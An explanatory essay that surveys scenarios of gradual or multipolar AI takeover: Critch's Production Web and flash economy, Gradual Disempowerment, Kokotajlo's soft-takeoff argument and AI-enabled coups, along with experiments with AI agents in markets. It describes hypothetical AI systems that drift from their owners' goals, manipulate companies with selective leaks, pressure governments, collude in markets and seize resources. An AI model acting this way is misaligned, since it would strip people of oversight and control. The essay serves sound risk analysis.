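A mere promise to keep the check-ins wouldn't help, because each board would still gain by breaking it. A binding agreement that took 2 points from any board that dropped its check-ins would change this. A board that dropped them alone would get 2 points instead of 4, and if both dropped them, each would get 0. Each board would then do better by keeping its check-ins, getting 3 points rather than 2 if the other board kept them and 1 rather than 0 if it didn't. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough.

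But someone has to detect violations and collect the penalty, and the agreement has to cover every serious competitor. In version 1c, it does not cover countries with looser rules. Critch also points to antitrust law as an obstacle, presumably because it restricts agreements among competitors.

The game also shows why Christiano wasn't satisfied. When both boards drop their check-ins, each gets one point less than if both had kept them. That loss must come from decisions the boards would have corrected. If the automated chief executives served their boards perfectly, there would be nothing to correct, and dropping the check-ins would just make both companies faster. The boards would still drop them, and would be right to, because each might get 3.5 points.

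Christiano said that the chief executive in Critch's story was clearly misaligned. He argued that alignment research is supposed to prevent exactly this kind of system, which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want. In his view, the scenario is dangerous precisely to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch replied that he doesn't divide systems into aligned and misaligned ones. He thinks researchers will find ways to make systems more aligned, but not perfectly aligned, and that it's unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is not. It is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

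This calculation can be read as the chance that a system makes a million decisions without a mistake, if each decision has a 99.99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent. If the mistakes all came from one shared flaw, so that the decisions were either all right or all wrong, the chance of making no mistakes would be 99.99%. More importantly, a company can survive some mistakes. It would make about 100 in a million decisions, and most companies survive far more than that. The mistakes would be fatal only if some of them were disastrous and irreversible.

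The number could also describe drift, with each decision leaving the system 99.99% as aligned as it was before. The calculation then assumes that nobody ever corrects the drift. If the board instead fully restored the system's alignment at a check-in after every 1,000 decisions, alignment would fall to about 90% before each check-in. With a check-in every 10,000 decisions it would fall to about 37%, and with none it would fall to practically nothing. Critch's arithmetic is therefore a better argument against dropping check-ins than against relying on slightly imperfect systems.

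A commenter suggested that the two men might really disagree about how hard check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system probably starts out only slightly misaligned, and the danger comes from boards that won't spare the time. But if a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort of training the system, the system's goals are a serious problem from the start.

### The price of keeping human values

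Christiano also thought that companies which looked after people would lose very little. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of her income and one investor saves only 95%, the the latter's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, it would fall by only about 31%. Either way, she would be thousands of times richer than at the start. Keeping humans safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of such an economy, so competition alone would take an extremely long time to eliminate it.

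Critch agreed that the disadvantage is tiny in the long run, but he was worried about the early years. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture comes to prefer fast, fully automated business. The change is too subtle to make the two societies' leaders meet and regulate it, but its small advantages add up, and the first society pulls ahead. The second feels threatened and allows a similar subculture to grow, and both eventually lose control to people and machines that care mainly about power.

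Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would win, when people with other values can also invest their money and wait. Critch suggested that the pro-automation groups in different societies would cooperate especially well because they shared a simple goal. Christiano asked for an example and objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would eliminate companies that cooperated like this. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both benefited. This argument is probably the weakest part of Critch's case, because ordinary companies with other goals can make that kind of deal too, so it doesn't explain why power-seekers would have the advantage.

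Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion of a world output of over $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn political leaders that everybody was going to die, including the leaders themselves. There would also be few enough governments to make bargaining feasible. Shulman thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but that they probably wouldn't.

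Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control of AI until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He and Christiano did not reach agreement, but they disagree less than it first appears. Shulman and Christiano accept that competition could make people use badly aligned systems, and Critch accepts that cheaper and better alignment would make people less tempted to use them. They mostly disagree about where an additional researcher would do more good. As written, though, version 1a depends on misalignment, because its companies pursue goals that their owners never chose and cannot read.

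Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered Critch's call for research on cooperation differently. She argued that if people can align an AI with its user, they can ask it to design AI systems that cooperate. Even an uncooperative system might become cooperative if it assigned some chance to its competitors doing the same. She concluded that solving alignment for one AI and one user might be nearly enough.

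For the boards, Kosoy's proposal amounts to asking the automated chief executives to draft the agreement. They might do this very well, and might find ways to detect cheating that no human lawyer would think of. The boards would still have to ask in time, and every important competitor would have to sign. The problem is with the boards rather than the machines, because Critch's boards are in a hurry and may not ask.

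### Gradual Disempowerment: the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest academic version of this kind of argument. It first explains why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do now. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that none of them can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we've never seen a society that could run without people.

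People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, most people lose both their wages and their influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment: people stay comfortable while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

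Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If machines can keep an ideology going, it no longer needs healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data for new models, and some models from other companies now slip into the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

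Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could be too. Its police and soldiers might also be machines, leaving nobody who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such remedies shift the burden from one system to another. Companies can also use their wealth to influence voters and laws, which helps them become richer.

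This adds an important step to Critch's story, in which regulators fail mostly because they are slow or because their countries fear falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government might lose its reason to protect people even if it were quick and well informed. Their argument also doesn't require companies to form a closed web or maximise production. But their account is less concrete than Critch's, and it is often hard to say what event would disprove it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

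### Disempowerment of everyone, or of nearly everyone?

The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is a set of rough notes that a critic wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that, if technical alignment were solved, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

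The critic argues that people may stop earning wages, but by default some of them will still own the companies, and AI can invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them. People with money would also decide which films, news and companions were worth producing, so they would keep their influence over culture. He finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would lose power if truthful AI systems were warning them. These leaders are few, and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

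Repeated dealings can solve the boards' dilemma. Suppose each board keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A board that drops them first gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 point in every later round. If there is always a better than 50% chance of another round, each board does better by keeping its check-ins. But each board must be able to see what the other is doing, and a board that expects to win the whole market soon has little reason to care about later rounds.

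Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership isn't the same as control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over the money. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On that reading, the comparison suggests an open struggle for power rather than a gradual loss that hardly anyone notices.

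A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf made a stronger point about property. Someone who loses her savings but can still work is unlikely to starve, but a pensioner who loses her pension may. If nobody can earn wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and one theft or one hostile government could ruin them. So capital can keep people rich only as long as somebody protects their claim to it.

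In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), Richard Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. He applies the idea to families, communities and nations as well as individuals. The benefits of efficiency arrive quickly and are easy to measure, while the longer-term benefits of autonomy are hard to count in economic models. A person living on dividends from the Production Web might be very rich and have almost no autonomy. Her income is therefore a poor measure of her security, though this doesn't show that she will lose that income.

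The critic tries to make the best case for the paper and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they spend much of what they produce on worthless goals of their own. People who use them still get ahead of people who don't. Warnings are embarrassing, so companies sell AI that plays down the danger, and customers prefer it. Eventually, to compete, people have to use systems that keep more than 99% of the value for themselves. He considers this coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers would have years to improve alignment while it was happening.

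In a separate exchange of comments, a defender of the paper doubted that better alignment methods would be enough. The safest systems might be much less capable than riskier ones, in which case competitive pressure would stop people from using them. Companies would then still run misaligned AI even after researchers had solved the alignment problem. As with Critch's boards, much depends on how large an advantage a company gets by cutting corners. If that advantage is as small as Christiano thinks, modest regulation could remove it, but nobody in either discussion has measured it.

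The critic would also rather wait, since people will understand a gradual problem better once it begins. Waiting is sensible as long as they keep the power to respond. Even in version 1c, people recognise the danger and ask for a shutdown, but by then they can't get one without a civil war.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The Production Web also depends on this assumption. If progress stopped while automated companies still needed human engineers or mechanics, the web wouldn't be closed, and those workers could go on strike.

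### How much have companies handed over?

The most direct evidence for the Production Web would be a growing share of business decisions that no human makes or checks. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They don't give a figure for either, saying only that companies had delegated a few choices to algorithms, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations, and that individual people still guided most economic activity.

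The January 2025 paper does report an indirect measure, the share of national output that goes to workers. In the United States, this share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. It should have fallen sharply if machines had already replaced most human work, so this is evidence that the later stages of the scenario hadn't begun when the paper came out. The century-long pattern is weak evidence of what companies have done since then with newer AI agents.

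The labour share is also a poor guide to who makes decisions. If a thousand managers approve whatever their software recommends, they have given up control, but their salaries still count as payment for human work. A robot that welds car doors can reduce the labour share without making any decisions. Even rising pay might be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues sketch one possible future, based on economists' simulations, in which wages grow while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

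## Flash economy: the same process within months

In version 1d of Critch's Production Web story, the takeover takes little more than a year. Critch calls the result a "flash economy". Its main actors are organisations that consist of software from the start, so they have no managers to replace and no boards that could insist on checking their decisions.

### From free software to free houses

In version 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin, on day 1. To encourage its use, CoinMart also releases open-source software that can negotiate in ordinary language. Developers use this software to build *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), whose rules and money are held in code that carries out transactions without a chief executive. These DAOs search the web for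 companies that could profit from dealing with each other, arrange the deals by email and take a commission in GasCoin. Five of them are running by day 30, and dozens by day 60.

Better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so most DAOs soon buy computing power from companies to experiment with new methods. By day 90, many can predict human institutions very reliably, including the stock market, and can infer private information from what they see. Some run anonymous news sites, and between days 90 and 100 they begin using them to leak true facts about companies, chosen to make the companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. They also pay mining, construction and robotics firms to start work on large, well-defended facilities within the first six months.

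In months 6 to 12, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys control of many large property companies and starts giving houses away. It hires 100,000 carpenters, who build 10,000 solar-powered houses a day with the help of robots. By the end of the year, robots have replaced most of the carpenters and construction has risen to 100,000 houses a day. Robotic farms provide free food. Many homeowners, whose property is losing value, receive free cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good.

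At the start of year two, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed country to give up its weapons. Some of the leaders agreed after visits from armed drones, and the public celebrates. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that mine materials and build more factories. One expands faster than the others, but they divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors to avoid a conflict. The story ends like the slower versions, with the machines using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

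The scenario depends heavily on public gratitude, which the houses alone can't explain. Even at 100,000 a day for the whole six months, the DAO would have built only about 18 million houses, enough for perhaps 70 million people. The rest of humanity's gratitude would have to come from cheap housing, free food and the DAOs' own news coverage.

The events of day 150 are harder to believe. One reader objected that nearly all of Critch's stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, although big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. This objection is stronger against the flash economy than against the slower versions. A company that takes nine months to approve a new supplier may eventually lose business to faster rivals, but it won't have signed with a DAO by day 150. The DAOs could perhaps manage with fewer partners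 if these included enough mines, builders and robot manufacturers.

### How fast the factories could spread

Critch says that each factory takes around six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more a day until its resources run out. He doesn't say how big a factory is. Suppose that each one covers a hectare and works for a single day, after which it shuts down but stays where it is. Starting from one factory, the number built after n days is then:

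1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5ⁿ = (5ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 4

The world has roughly 15 billion hectares of land.

| Day | Factories built so far | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,906 | almost none |
| 10 | 12 million | 0.08% |
| 12 | 305 million | 2% |
| 13 | 1.5 billion | 10% |
| 14 | 7.6 billion | 51% |
| 15 | 38 billion | more than all of it |

The land runs out during the fifteenth day. If the factories kept working, their number would multiply by six each day, and the land would last just over 13 days. The starting number makes little difference, because starting with 1,000 factories shortens the time by only about four days. On day 10, the factories would cover an area slightly smaller than England. A government that then took a week to agree on a response would be too late.

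But nothing physical could grow like this for long. Critch's only stated limit is that a factory eventually uses up its resources, and he leaves out energy, heat and transport. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes roughly 20 gigajoules, and a hectare of solar panels supplies about 35 gigajoules on an average day, enough for less than 2 tonnes. If a one-hectare factory contains 1,000 tonnes of steel, a modest amount for an industrial plant of that size, it would need more than a year and a half to collect the energy for just the steel in one copy of itself. Even a factory with only 10 tonnes would need about 30 times the energy its panels supply to make the steel for five copies a day.

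Coal or nuclear power could supply more energy, but most of it would end up as heat. Making 5,000 tonnes of steel a day on every hectare would release several hundred times as much heat as the sun delivers there. Machines would also have to carry new factories from the middle of the covered area to its edge, where there is free land. If the factories spread outwards in a circle, the edge would have to move about 2,700 kilometres between day 13 and day 14.

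If copying took as long as the solar calculation suggests, 1,000 factories would need nearly 40 years to cover the land. In Critch's story, the DAOs have well-defended facilities and the nuclear powers have disarmed before the first of these factories appears, so a slower spread would delay extinction and might give people decades to respond, but it would not necessarily give them back control.

### Several systems, and very little time

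Clarke and Martin describe the flash economy as a version of brain-in-a-box with several winners. In their summary, a key breakthrough allows several systems to become superintelligent over several months, which is fast but slow enough for them to share their new abilities. Critch's text begins with released software, and he describes the DAOs by what they can do rather than how intelligent they are. But his story does need a cause like Clarke and Martin's breakthrough to explain how a bargaining program learns to predict the stock market in 90 days. The DAOs' research into better AI might amount to an intelligence explosion spread across many systems.

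The politics also differ from those of brain-in-a-box. The software is public, so no system has to escape from a laboratory, and no single system has to outgrow all the others. The DAOs do much of their work openly with willing partners, and most people are delighted. Inspecting laboratories would not help, nor would keeping one especially dangerous program switched off.

The slower Production Web gives people years to respond. In version 1c, governments demand reports and banks adapt. These efforts fail, but a better-organised world might have made them work. In version 1d, the DAOs have started building their defended facilities before governments can organise any opposition. Case-by-case repairs, which keep society working for a while in Christiano's stories, would barely have begun by then.

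Critch wants readers to focus on the robust agent-agnostic process, meaning competition that favours faster production whoever carries it out, rather than on the speed. He takes no position on how fast the story could really happen. He includes fast stories partly because machines make more of the decisions in them, so a computer scientist can more easily specify exactly what is happening. Researchers could first learn to prevent a fast story and then see what changes when people carry out some of the steps more slowly.

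In a comment on the post, Martin argued that speed does affect how much people have to get wrong. In a slow scenario, they must keep failing to coordinate even when they have the opportunity and good reasons to shut the systems down. He could think of no exact precedent, but considered the response to covid and the lead-up to the Second World War close. A fast scenario requires much less of this failure, because the systems turn harmful before people have much chance to act. Martin therefore thought a slow takeoff was safer, but that slowness helped less against many systems than against one. He expected failures involving many systems to be the main danger if takeoff is slow enough.

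This argument applies once a fast scenario's preconditions are in place, and those of the flash economy are hard to meet. The flash economy requires less human failure than the Production Web, but it also requires a sudden jump in AI ability and an economy that newcomers can enter within five months.

It isn't obvious why three DAOs would remain at the end. If the number of factories grows fivefold each day, a DAO with a one-day lead has five times as many as its nearest rival. That DAO would need a good reason to settle for a share of the planet, such as the damage the others could do before they lost. Critch accepts that a single system could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thinks several systems are more likely to do so, because competition would favour those that build quickly and a system without rivals has less reason to hurry.

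### The flash war

Critch also tells a military version. Two countries develop AI to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. In the first variant, each country's system automatically retaliates with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the second variant, people watch the system's reports, but they have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. The same malfunction misleads one country's team into starting a war that kills everyone.

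Better detectors would make the war less likely. Suppose each country's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of raising a false alarm that leads to war. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such alarm is about 10%, and halving the error rate lowers it to about 5%. Critch argues that an error is so deadly only because each country relies on threatening to annihilate the other. So reducing distrust or agreeing on ways to de-escalate would also help. Clarke and Martin would probably count this story as a war rather than a takeover, since no AI system ends up in charge of the future.

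### Markets that move too fast for people

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed, briefly wiping out nearly a trillion dollars, and largely recovered within about half an hour. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite the usual explanation that automated trading programs set off the collapse by reacting to one another in fractions of a second.

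The flash crash is a precedent mainly for the speed of Critch's story. The programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, and they could only trade. The loss was mostly on paper and soon reversed. An exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can undo the construction of a factory in the same way.

More capable traders could make a crash worse without planning to. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how language models trade, then simulated a stock market with hundreds of agents that traded the same way. In their simulation of the 2010 crash, prices fell 9.2%. When they added 400 agents that sell when prices fall, the drop grew to 17.3%, although nobody had told the agents to act together. Automatic halts and strict loss limits removed this effect, as long as they worked independently of the language model.

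Such agents already exist outside simulations. Wang and Saxena write that the trading platform Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts run by AI agents by September 2026, though this figure doesn't measure how much money they move. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, said investors still used AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change rapidly. The Bank is studying whether agents would follow one another, and whether regulators need circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could stop trading across a whole market. In November, Jakubowski's (2026) *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents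 might also collude.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 column, describes a scenario in which the problem spreads beyond finance. In July 2028, a minor bug at an internet company leads other companies' AI agents to move their work elsewhere. Agents at cloud firms mistake the extra traffic for an attack, agents at power companies impose blackouts, and self-driving cars stop in the streets and block ambulances. Hundreds of people die, even though each agent is doing what its owner wanted. Engineers eventually restore order. A cascade like this is a disaster but not a takeover, because afterward the agents own nothing and can't resist repairs.

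### AI agents that bargain

CoinMart's software mainly needs to be good at making deals, and several experiments have tested how well current AI systems do this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

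Anthropic also ran markets in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more on average when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated their deals just as fair as everyone else rated theirs. This is relevant to a part of Critch's story that may seem far-fetched, the idea that people could keep losing ground to better bargainers and still feel content. But the losses were a few dollars, and the participants were volunteers in a friendly market.

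Agents do much worse in some other markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade an imaginary good. Each buyer knows only the most it can pay, and each seller only the least it can accept. In theory, there should be six trades per round at $2. When people traded, prices typically differed from $2 by 11.8% in the first round and 3.5% in the fifth.

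None of the AI markets did as well. In the best one, which used the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the distance shrank from 27.6% to 11.7%, and by the last round traders were capturing 91% of the possible gains. Traders running the larger GPT-5.4 captured only 36% to 67%, depending on the round, because they often improved their offers by a cent at a time without ever closing a deal. Struski and colleagues warn that odd prices among AI traders may therefore be poor evidence of collusion, which makes it harder for regulators to find what Hall described.

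*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses such as restaurants. Leading models came close to the best possible result with an ideal search tool, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering something better. This puts strong competitive pressure on businesses to be fast, though developers might be able to fix the flaw in the shopping agents that causes it.

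Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect a large economy of AI agents to emerge unplanned and closely tied to the human one. They would prefer a "sandbox economy" with some insulation, so that a crash among the agents doesn't spread to the human economy. They suggest, among other things, giving agents their own currency. In Critch's story, the trouble starts with a new currency for software, GasCoin, which pays for mines and construction work from the beginning. Tomašev and colleagues instead want regulators to control the exchange between agent money and ordinary money. They add that no single actor controls how well insulated the agents' economy is, so governments and companies would have to agree on it.

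### From bargaining to owning factories

Project Deal is roughly comparable to the early weeks of Critch's calendar, when DAOs arrange deals by email. The abilities he gives them by day 90 are far beyond these results, since agents that struggle in a market of 22 traders are unlikely to predict human institutions reliably. Newer models may do better, but the larger GPT-5.4 performed poorly, which suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically a better trader.

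The nearest thing to an AI-owned business is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's first AI manager lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate the AI and it still ran into legal difficulties. The shop improved quickly, but it sells goods that other companies make.

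A DAO with factories would also need robots that can mine, build and repair other machines, and a legal system or an army to protect what it owned. In Project Deal, the agents could not deliver the goods they sold, so people brought them to the office and swapped them by hand.

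## Soft takeoff: one project pulls ahead in an already transformed world

"Soft takeoff" describes how quickly AI improves, not who ends up in control. Both parts of *What failure looks like* can happen during a soft takeoff, as can the slower Production Web, and a soft takeoff could also end well. But people often use the phrase for one particular takeover scenario, in which AI improves gradually over several years, the whole world becomes richer and more advanced, and a single project still gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

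The scenario comes from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, in which Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30% chance that such a future would include one project able to take over the world. He later found a mistake and withdrew the argument, though he kept several of its premises.

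### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo compares armies from different periods using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had a lead of that size over the entire world of thirty years earlier. In one of his examples, the best naval fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. No country took over the world, because several were always about equally advanced and kept one another in check.

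He admits he isn't a historian. A reader also pointed out that an AI company with secret technology is more like a single company sent back thirty years than a country thirty years ahead. An arms manufacturer that arrived in 1910 with blueprints from 1939 would still have had to build the tanks.

If progress is ten times faster, three years bring as much change as thirty used to. If it is a hundred times faster, 0.3 years, or a little under four months, is enough. Kokotajlo thought technology projects quite often had leads of between 0.3 and 3 years.

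He argued that a project doesn't need to invent more than the rest of the world combined to pull ahead. Many people had told him that no project could invent that much. Suppose each project can either publish a discovery or keep it secret. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret can use them along with everything other projects publish. The other projects make far more discoveries between them, but no single rival can use as many. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing.

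The leader has to stop its secrets from getting out. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't become 10 to 100 times faster just because technology does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but still took four years longer than the US to make its first bomb. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad and failed, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI project would have to guard one organisation for a few years.

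The leader also has to pay its bills without selling its best work. Kokotajlo's example was DeepMind, which in 2019 was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense.

In Kokotajlo's sketch of how this might go, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, with unlimited money from investors or governments. The leader starts a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months, but progress is so fast by then that six months may be enough. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress, so the lead reaches the required 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster. Kokotajlo gives a figure of 15 to 150 years, which is three times what his assumptions imply.

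Christiano objected that secrecy would cost too much. A company that sells access to its technology can spend the revenue on computers and further development. In an economy booming because of AI, a company that refused to sell would fall behind, and investors who could afford to fund it one year might be relatively poor the next. One commenter suggested that a company could sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the boom.

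### Confusing ideas with years

The mistake was about how long the leader could keep its lead. A lead can be measured by how many ideas the leader has that its nearest rival lacks, or by how long the rival will take to get to where the leader is now. Kokotajlo had treated these measures as the same, but when everyone's research speeds up, the same number of ideas amounts to less time.

Suppose that at the industrial pace a project discovers 10 important ideas a year, and that the leader is 30 ideas ahead.

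| Pace of progress | Ideas per year | Time to catch up by 30 ideas | Lead needed for domination | The same lead in ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 10 | 3 years | 30 years | 300 |
| 10 times faster | 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 300 |
| 100 times faster | 1,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 300 |

The leader starts with a three-year lead, which amounts to 30 ideas. Domination takes a lead of 300 ideas, however fast progress is. Once progress is ten times faster, 300 ideas amount to a three-year lead, but the original 30 amount to only 0.3 years. The leader therefore has to make its lead in ideas ten times bigger. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

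He explained the mistake with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader stays three years ahead and the original argument works.

Suppose the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from published work. The leader is then like the front car of two, with 90% of its acceleration coming from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The front car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time becomes much shorter.

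Much depends, then, on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research. Kokotajlo guessed that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company. To test this with invented numbers, suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year when progress is ten times faster and 1,000 when it is a hundred times faster. Its nearest rival gets all the same public ideas, plus secret ideas equal to 5% of the leader's total. The leader starts 30 ideas ahead and needs to be 300 ahead.

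| Share of the leader's ideas that are its own secrets | Time needed at 10 times the pace | Time needed at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 years | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 11 years | 13 months |

In this example, 30% is enough at the faster pace. At the slower pace it takes eleven years, and a takeoff might well be over by then. The calculation leaves out leaks, which would lengthen these times, and the possibility that extra ideas make research faster, which would shorten them.

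Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were common. He also thought that one project was "probably" more likely to dominate during an AI takeoff than in earlier periods, since spying wouldn't speed up as much as research. But he had come to think that a version of Christiano's second story was the more likely route to disaster.

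### How a company could win without an army

Christiano and Kokotajlo had disagreed less than Kokotajlo thought. Christiano said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could pull ahead in the same way. If one project had more computing power than all the others combined, it would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and he would call it a coalition of states.

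Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting the United States. The company would use lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery", and technology would make it much better at all three. Small groups have often gained control of much larger ones. He usually assumed that AI systems the company had built or bought would have taken over the company first.

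This makes the size of the lead less important. A company that works through a government needs enough political skill to outmanoeuvre officials and rival lobbyists, but it doesn't need better weapons than every army in the world. It may never have the kind of thirty-year lead that the 1939 comparison requires.

### Who takes over

A project consists of people and machines, so we can't tell just from its victory whether an AI takeover has happened. A takeover has happened if a misaligned AI seizes control directly or through a company it controls, even if human executives and ministers still sign every order.

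If the executives or ministers are in charge and the AI obeys them, people have taken over. This wasn't Kokotajlo's main worry. He thought people who had aligned their AI might choose not to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on human takeover, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Better alignment could prevent an AI takeover but make this kind of coup easier, because an obedient system is more useful to the plotters.

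A coup by people using AI could also turn into a takeover by the AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also win without conquering anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could become almost the entire world economy.

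Today, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that a modest lead could instead become enormous once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. For example, if two economies grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach the point of doubling every two years, the same 14-year lead will equal seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

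Copying and trade would help other countries keep up with the leader. A country with less than half of world output could not pull ahead by refusing to trade, because the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought estimates that its share could rise to about 70% if its AI lead helped it as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain.

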